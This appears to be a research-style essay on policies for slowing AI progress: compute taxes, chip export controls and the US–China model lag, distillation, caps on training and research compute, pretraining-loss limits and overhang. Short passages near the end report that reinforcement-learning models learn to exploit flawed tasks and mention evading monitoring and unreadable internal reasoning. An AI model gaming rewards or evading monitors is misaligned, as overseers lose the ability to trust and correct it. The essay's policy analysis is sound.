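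ITIF expects a US tax to slow American productivity growth but not AI progress worldwide, because investment would move abroad. Both could happen if only one country imposed the tax. A worldwide tax would remove the incentive to move investment abroad, and it would also weaken the objection about productivity. If a 100% tax delays effective compute by only 3.3 months, it delays most of the benefits of AI by 3.3 months too. The harm would be much greater only if buyers responded strongly to the price or the tax slowed later growth, and in either case the tax would also slow AI more.

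## What chip export controls show about lag and growth

No tax has yet made AI chips scarce, but US export controls have made them scarce in China by restricting sales of the most advanced US chips since October 2022. If the controls leave Chinese developers with a fraction of the compute they would otherwise have, the arithmetic of one-time cuts and slower growth should apply to them too.

A level shift would keep Chinese models a roughly constant number of months behind American ones, while a slope change would make the lag widen. In the illustrative case, if the controls held the growth of China's compute to 2x a year instead of 4x, the lag would widen by 3.3 months a year and would have widened by more than a year since the controls began. If China's compute grew 3x a year, the lag would widen by only 1.4 months a year, which would be hard to detect.

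### The difference in compute

The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one.

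The ratio between individual companies is smaller, presumably because more laboratories and other customers share the American chips. Parrack puts a leading American laboratory's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5x. The table shows the lag each ratio implies in the illustrative case. Its last column adds full research feedback and assumes that each country must make its own algorithmic progress.

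| American compute as a multiple of Chinese | Lag if both have the same algorithms | Lag with full research feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5x (one laboratory against another) | 6.0 months | 10.8 months |
| 7x (countries, Epoch AI) | 9.4 months | 16.8 months |
| 9x (countries, Forethought) | 10.6 months | 19.0 months |

The ratio of the US share to China's may have risen from about five to seven. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cited Epoch AI estimates of 70 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China, which give the lower ratio. However, these estimates may not count the same chips as the shares that give a ratio of seven. If the rise is real, it would add only 1.6 months to the lag.

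Chinese chipmakers are much further behind than these ratios suggest. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, the largest of them, will produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia. The data centre Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's biggest for AI, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) forecasts that it will stay far behind until at least 2028. China would therefore have far less compute if it had to rely on Huawei alone.

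### Whether the lag has widened

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. That comparison includes models up to December 2025. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months for November 2026. This is close to the earlier average, though Wang may have measured the lead differently.

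Most recent measurements instead compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This gap differs from the one between Chinese and American models because, although the best open-weight models are now Chinese, some are American, and some Chinese models are closed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model reached each open-weight model's score and the day that open-weight model's weights became public.

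| Open-weight model | Country | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 2026 | 175 |

Each of the three Chinese models was closer to the frontier than the one before. The company that makes Ergo can buy any chip it likes, yet Ergo was much further behind than either Kimi model. An open-weight model's lag therefore depends on more than access to chips.

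A model's lag is also smallest at release. K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December, 29 days after its release, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The measured gap is therefore larger just before a release than just after it.

Averaging over several models reduces this problem. Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at three months in October 2025 and at four months for the period since January 2026. On the ECI scale, the gap was about 7 points in the first estimate and 8 in the second, so it widened slightly at most.

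The gap is larger for hacking ability. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, with earlier closed models and found a lag of six to seven months. That summer, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 short tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI warned that the result didn't predict whether open models would soon match the large jumps that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

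When the frontier moves fast, even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in what models can do at a given time. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a joint British and American government assessment of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may tune their models to public benchmarks, so the shortest published lags are probably underestimates.

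The longer series also differ on when the gap was widest. The same 17-benchmark comparison found the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found the largest gap, almost ten months, at the release of DeepSeek-V3 one month earlier, and gaps of about 2 to 3.5 months more recently. Both could be right, because R1 was V3 with further training in reasoning, which moved it much closer to the frontier. But a series that can change so much in a month is unreliable for estimating how fast the gap is growing or shrinking.

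None of these series shows the lag widening by 3.3 months a year, so it is hard to believe that China's growth rate halved unless something else was narrowing the gap. A widening of one or two months a year could easily go unnoticed.

### Why the lag is shorter than the compute ratio implies

Most of the measured gaps are shorter than the 10.6 months that a ninefold deficit implies in the illustrative case. A seven-month lag corresponds to a 4.3-fold deficit in effective compute, and a three-month lag to a 1.9-fold deficit.

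The ratio between laboratories may explain much of this, since the expected lag at 3.5x is six months. Effective compute may also be growing faster than in the illustrative case. If it grows 28x a year, the higher estimate used earlier, a ninefold deficit would cause a lag of only 7.9 months.

Neither explanation accounts for individual training runs. Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, about two weeks after xAI released Grok 4. By Epoch AI's estimates, Qwen3 used about a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute, and it scored 2 points lower on the ECI. In the illustrative case, a hundredfold deficit should mean a lag of 22 months, but Qwen3 came out only about three months after OpenAI's o3, which scored slightly higher. Grok 4 is an extreme comparison because xAI used an unusually large amount of compute for the capability it achieved. GPT-5, by a speculative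 estimate, used about 14 times as much compute as Qwen3, which would still imply a lag of almost 13 months.

Chinese developers also improved their models quickly without much larger training runs. DeepSeek's V3 update of March 2025 used an estimated 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 136.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in November and scored 145. Almost all of the improvement must therefore have come from A, which here includes anything learned from other companies' models.

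### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of efficient training under the controls. Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.84 million on the more powerful H100. Nvidia designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with the first controls. DeepSeek saved compute with a mixture-of-experts design, a form of attention that needs less memory, and lower-precision arithmetic.

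The 2.788 million hours are less informative about DeepSeek's total resources. About 2,000 chips could supply them in two months, but the figure doesn't show how many chips the company had. It measures C but not X, so it leaves out the experiments that led to the design, any failed runs, and the later training that turned V3 into R1. A laboratory's C can be small because its X was large.

Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 also makes V3 look unusually efficient, because Llama 3.1 does not use a mixture-of-experts design. In August 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI estimates used 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 139.6. DeepSeek released V3.1 the same month, with 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a score of 138.5. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores are almost the same. One comparison is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that chip scarcity had made DeepSeek far more efficient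 than an American company working at a similar scale.

Josephson notes that V3's most important methods work best at large scale, and expects hardware controls to slow the discovery of such methods without stopping progress. The effect on China could be small if someone else makes the discoveries. Laboratories with more chips can test mixture-of-experts models at many sizes, and once they publish the results, everyone can use them.

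### Learning from American models

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is the most disputed explanation for the short lag. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw this as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Parrack argues that the US can't rely on its lead if China can distil American models, steal their weights or copy algorithmic secrets.

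Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, and people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) gives Moonshot's reply that K3 improved through original work on its architecture, not by copying existing models. It lists a new optimiser, two changes to attention and a sparse mixture-of-experts design, none of which a company could get from another model's answers. It also treats K3.1 Pro as a counterexample to the American account, since Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defences.

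Both accounts could be partly true, because a better architecture reduces the compute needed to learn from a given set of text, while distillation supplies better text. K3.1 Pro had a shorter lag than K3, which is some evidence against heavy dependence on distillation. But Moonshot could have used outputs collected earlier, and nobody outside the companies knows how well the defences worked.

Distillation makes a follower's progress depend partly on the leader's. Suppose Chinese laboratories working alone would improve more slowly every year. If they can also learn from each new American model within a few months of its release, their lag will still stay at a few months. A constant lag is therefore compatible with slower growth in what they could do alone.

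Published research has the same effect. Parrack estimates that a 3.5x compute advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast. If Chinese laboratories had to find every improvement themselves at that slower pace, A would grow 1.8x a year instead of 3x in the illustrative case, and their lag would at first widen by 2.5 months a year. The lag has not widened this way, possibly because ideas spread quickly rather than because a shortage of chips has no effect on research.

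### Chips the ratio may miss

China's effective supply of compute is uncertain, and each doubling of it would shorten the predicted lag by 3.3 months. Chinese developers could keep using the H800s they bought before the United States banned their sale in October 2023. Smuggling adds an unknown number of newer chips. It could also supply high-bandwidth memory, a component that limits Huawei's production. But Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028.

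Rented chips may matter more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that there is no cap on how much advanced compute a Chinese customer can use remotely, and that cloud providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. If Chinese laboratories rented as much compute as they had at home, a 9x compute deficit would fall to 4.5x or less, and the expected lag would fall from 10.6 months to 7.3.

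Estimates of China's compute in H100-equivalents, such as those in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, could also be too high, because they reflect only peak speed. A Chinese chip may do less useful work than its peak speed suggests. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

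The controls have also changed. After the ban on the H800, Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, and in December 2025 the US president agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Because the cut in C kept changing, even a perfect record of the lag would not show the effect of one fixed policy.

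Epoch AI's series also begins after the first controls, so it provides no baseline for estimating how far behind China would have been without them. American companies have more revenue and, as Wang notes, attract many Chinese researchers, so some of the lag would probably exist even with unrestricted chip sales.

Under the export controls, Chinese developers could copy from American laboratories, whose chips were unrestricted. If a worldwide tax cut every laboratory's compute by the same share, there would be no unrestricted leader to copy. A worldwide cut could therefore delay progress by longer than the lag that the same cut causes in one country.

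## Limits aimed at the growth rate, and what happens when they end

A tax slows AI only to the extent that buyers respond to the price. Governments or AI companies could instead limit a quantity directly, such as the size of the largest training run. The idea gained support in the summer of 2026, when over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published a list of possible rules in *How to pace the US frontier*.

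Different proposals limit physical compute (C), experiment compute (X), algorithmic efficiency (A), or effective compute (E) as a whole. Because C, X and A depend on each other, limiting one usually changes the others.

### Growth targets and fixed caps on training runs

A proposal known as the 0.2 OOMs/year target would limit growth in the largest training run to 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the limit is 1.58x a year, or tenfold in five years. At the recent rate of 5x a year, tenfold growth takes about 17 months.

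Such a target changes the slope of the growth curve directly. In the illustrative case, cutting the growth of C from 4x a year to 1.58x slows the growth of E from 12x a year to 4.8x. A 1,000-fold increase in E then takes 20 months longer, and a 1,000,000-fold increase takes 40 months longer.

Scale-dependent methods make the target more restrictive. With s = 0.4, as before, the delay for a 1,000-fold increase rises from 20 to 36 months. But the target doesn't limit experiments, so laboratories could move chips from final training runs to experiments. That would probably help only a little. Experiments already took most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024, so using all of it for experiments would have less than doubled X.

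The target is close to the rate at which chips get cheaper. Computation per dollar grows about 1.49x a year, so spending on the largest permitted run could rise by about 6 per cent a year. If the limit grew more slowly than 1.49x a year, the largest permitted run would cost less every year, so more and more developers could afford a larger one once the limit ended.

A fixed cap stops the growth of C. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way), has drafted an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest runs have passed. If A kept growing 3x a year regardless of compute, a run at the cap would match one of today's 10²⁶ FLOP runs in a little over four years. With s = 0.4, new ideas alone would take almost 12 years to make up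 the difference. In either case the cap would eventually lose its effect, which is why the agreement also restricts research on algorithms.

### Caps on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Capabilities research includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating training data, training more capable models, and running AI systems that help with any of these. The cap therefore limits both X and C.

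In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and another 2 per cent to serve customers whose conversations it also trains on. Under a cap on these uses, it would move most of this compute to paying customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research produce better AI researchers at an accelerating pace.

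The illustrative case gives a similar figure under three assumptions: the company's total compute keeps growing 4x a year, the share used for capabilities would otherwise have stayed at 66 per cent, and compute drives all algorithmic progress. Cutting that share from 66 to 15 per cent reduces C and X by a factor of 4.4, which causes a delay of 12.8 months. If algorithmic progress didn't depend on compute at all, the delay would be 7.2 months. The match with Larsen and Dean's estimate may be partly luck, since growth rates would not stay constant in an intelligence explosion.

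The calculation also shows a weakness of the cap. As long as total compute keeps growing, a constant percentage causes a level shift, delaying a tenfold increase in effective compute by 12 months and a 1,000-fold increase by less than 13 months. The AI Futures Project also criticizes constant shares because they gain most of their extra time at relatively low capability levels. It would rather have that time later, when progress is more dangerous and AI systems are good enough to help with safety research.

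A limit would change the slope only if the permitted share kept falling. If total compute grows 4x a year, holding X constant means cutting the share from 15 per cent to 3.8 per cent after one year and 0.9 per cent after two. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for restrictions on research compute that governments can adjust, and for a tax on deploying AI above a certain capability.

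The AI Futures Project's August proposal also has adjustable limits. Companies would have to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research, and the government would change these minimums in response to measured capabilities. Regulators would find it hard to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the results and code from their safety research. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The group's forecast assumes that safety research would still advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would, on top of the 5 per cent left for capabilities research.

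A cap on research compute becomes more effective as AI takes over research. In the model Tadepalli uses, cutting research compute 4.4-fold slows software progress by about half while people do the research, and by 77 per cent once AI systems running on the same capped chips do nearly all of it.

Regulators could also limit which AI systems companies use for research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This delay would have little effect while AI contributes little to research, but a much larger one if each generation of models sharply accelerated work on the next. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer compute caps but would ideally combine them with a lag, because a cap slows progress immediately and a lag has more effect in the long term.

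### Limits on algorithms while compute grows

MIRI's agreement would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It would also cap training runs, so it would restrain both the hardware and algorithmic factors of effective compute.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a different arrangement, called Plan A, in which the US and China make a deal in 2029, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, and all AI research becomes public. Companies can still look for better algorithms, but an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. The AI Futures Project recommends this plan but doesn't expect governments to adopt it.

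According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the deal pauses software progress from about 2030, but the stock of compute keeps growing, about 5x a year until 2033 and then between 1.3x and 2x a year until 2040. Compute increases roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The plan relies on hardware because a larger model that reasons in readable text is probably safer than a smaller, more efficient one that reasons in internal codes people can't read.

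If efficiency gains depend on scale, A rises with compute even when the methods are frozen. With s = 0.4, a 100-fold increase in compute raises A by a factor of 6.3, so E rises 630-fold. However, s could be much lower for the methods of 2030.

More compute also makes the ban harder to maintain. If the exponent λ on experiment compute is between 0.5 and 1, a laboratory with 100 times as many chips could find improvements 10 to 100 times as fast. Larger runs make it easier to notice which methods work well at scale. The consortium would therefore have to hold back a growing number of promising ideas each year. A cap on compute would make the ban easier to maintain, because it makes new methods harder to discover and reduces the value of methods whose benefits depend on scale.

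### Limits on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes limiting the result of pretraining instead of its inputs. He argues that developers should adopt pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. Companies would agree on a loss, perhaps combined with other measurements, and commit not to go below it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

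Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761. OpenAI would reach that range in five to six months at the pace since February 2026, but in about three to four years at the earlier pace. How soon a limit in that range would have any effect therefore depends on whether the recent acceleration lasts.

A loss limit caps pretraining E whether the growth comes from C or A. If a better method triples A, a developer at the limit can reach the same loss with a third of the compute but cannot train a stronger base model. The limit therefore holds even if C and A depend on each other in ways nobody has measured. Mowshowitz quotes someone at METR who considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

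The limit doesn't cover reinforcement learning, though. Kaplan supports shared measures for pacing but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. First, a limit could have blocked GPT-4.5 while permitting o3, which has a higher loss but is more capable. Second, a company could make its measured loss worse without weakening its model, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports.

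Kaplan's third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment (AI behaviour that departs from what people intended). A model trained by reward learns whatever earns the reward, including ways to exploit a badly designed task. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica adds that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

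In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could probably build still smarter ones despite the limit. They still support the proposal. They see this possibility as a reason to add other limits, and they expect the benefit of establishing a real standard to outweigh the shift towards reinforcement learning. Kaplan suggests also tracking capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

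Companies would also need a common way to measure loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token directly would make Anthropic look much closer to the limit than it is. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this fairly easily by testing every company on one shared dataset.

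### Three paths after a limit ends

A limit may end because it expires, a court strikes it down or a government changes its mind. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, progress could then resume at its old rate from the lower level, catch up fully to where it would have been without the limit, or catch up partway.

Suppose a cap holds C constant for two years while A keeps growing 3x a year. At the end, E is 9 times its starting value, instead of the 144 times it would have reached without the cap. If developers have kept acquiring chips and can combine them into larger runs, this 16-fold difference is the overhang. The table shows the third year. In the middle row, developers recover a factor of 4 out of the missing 16.

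| After the cap ends | Growth of E in year three | E at the end of year three | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old growth resumes from the lower level | 12x | 108 | 13.4 months |
| Partial catch-up | 48x | 432 | 6.7 months |
| Full catch-up | 192x | 1,728 | none |

AI Impacts expects an outcome between the extremes. Developers learn from each generation of models, so a 10²⁸ FLOP run would go better for a team that had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, investors, talented staff and useful data, and they speed up research. A developer under a limit misses some of this, so it is less likely to catch up fully after the limit ends.

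Larsen and colleagues argue that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. The form it takes depends on the type of limit. Under a loss limit, companies accumulate better algorithms that they have not used in a frontier model. Other companies could steal these algorithms, or the developer could use them as soon as the limit ended. A cap on research compute leaves chips with customers or safety teams, and companies could quickly move them back to research. If companies can't use their newest models for research, they accumulate capable models that are ready for that work.

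If a loss limit held pretraining E constant for two years while chips and methods both kept improving at the illustrative rates, the overhang would be 144-fold instead of 16-fold. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit algorithmic progress in pretraining as well. The overhang in overall capability would be smaller than one would expect from the 144-fold figure, because training after pretraining could still improve models under the limit.

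Under the research equation, a cap on research compute could leave little lasting delay. Suppose the 15 per cent cap has caused its full delay of 12.8 months and then ends. The chips return to capabilities work, and the delay falls to 5.7 months as soon as developers complete full-sized training runs. Experiments also resume at their old scale, with more easy ideas left to find, so the delay keeps shrinking. With λ = 1, it is less than a month after one year, although the equation leaves out researchers and the experience they gain from training large models.

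A tax creates much less of this problem. AI Impacts notes that overhang doesn't apply to policies that raise the cost of compute. Companies that bought fewer chips because of a tax would have no idle chips to switch on when the tax ended, and would have to wait for factories to make more.

A limit that tightens or loosens gradually also avoids a sudden jump. AI Impacts recommends deciding in advance what will follow a cap, such as a slowly rising ceiling or safety tests that large training runs must pass. If the limit is permanent and nobody can evade it, the overhang doesn't matter.

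### Dry tinder in Plan A

Forethought objects to Plan A because the overhang keeps growing throughout the deal. It compares the chips and unused algorithms to dry tinder stored in a city while its people try to keep a fire outside the gates.

The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.7 in the research equation. If the deal broke down in 2033, after a 100-fold increase in compute, the explosion would be 25 times as fast, so what would have taken a year would take two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, and the same progress would take less than a day. Anyone who broke the deal could also immediately use the algorithms that the consortium had banned.

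Plan A tries to prevent this with mutually assured compute destruction. Each side places its data centres where the other can destroy them, and destroys the other's if it detects a violation. Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. A government that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. It would also have to destroy factories and robots, or the rival could soon rebuild. The government would be accepting certain, immediate losses to avert a danger that might still be in dispute.

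The seriousness of the objection depends on what would happen without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 per cent, Plan A could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise have existed.

Forethought leans towards the reverse policy of halting chip and factory construction while improving software slowly. That would leave less unused compute if the agreement fails. It would also slow research as long as experiments need chips, although AI systems doing their own research could still accelerate progress with a fixed stock of chips. The main drawbacks are that more efficient models may be harder to understand and that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware. Forethought would still start with software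 progress, because switching to hardware later only requires building more chips, whereas switching the other way requires destroying valuable ones. It is sympathetic to Plan A overall and unsure which approach is safer.

### Whether a temporary delay is worth having

Larsen and colleagues respond to the overhang argument by saying that a temporary delay makes things worse only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time. The limit might also stay in place, or governments might lift it slowly enough to prevent a jump.

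In the example of the two-year cap, full catch-up gives society more time at lower capability but less at higher capability. Under the cap, effective compute takes two years instead of 10.6 months to grow ninefold, so society gains 13.4 months at lower capability. During catch-up, the next 192-fold increase takes 12 months instead of 25.4, so society loses 13.4 months at higher capability. If growth only returns to its old rate, society keeps the extra time.

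AI Impacts thinks time is worth more near the most dangerous capabilities, because researchers then have more powerful models to study and know more about what they are dealing with. On that view, an early limit followed by full catch-up is a bad exchange of later time for earlier time. It could still be worthwhile if people urgently needed the earlier months, for example to improve security before AI could automate research. Larsen and colleagues believe people urgently need that time now, because they consider alignment, security and society's preparations all inadequate.

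Critics also object to slowing down for reasons unrelated to overhang. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position. Leicht finds pacing more sensible, since governments could speed up or slow down depending on how well institutions were coping, but warns that many of the proposed mechanisms are flawed and that pacing has no agreed definition. A cap on training runs also reduces the leaders' advantage, because followers can keep growing until they reach it. More companies then end up at the frontier, so a future race would involve more competitors.

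Much of the American debate concerns China. Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because its ninefold advantage in compute will become a larger advantage in research speed as AI does more of the research. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its chips and the United States could not. China has about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI alone has 10 to 15 per cent. If a cap limited OpenAI to spending 15 per cent of its compute on capabilities while a pooled Chinese project spent 66 per cent, the Chinese project would have roughly three to four times as much compute for that work.

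The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. The short lag of Chinese models behind American ones somewhat supports this, but the effect would fade if Chinese laboratories caught up and had to make their own discoveries. Plan A could make that happen sooner, since it makes algorithms public and lets China's share of the world's compute rise to 20 per cent by 2040. Forethought worries that if the deal then collapsed, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today.
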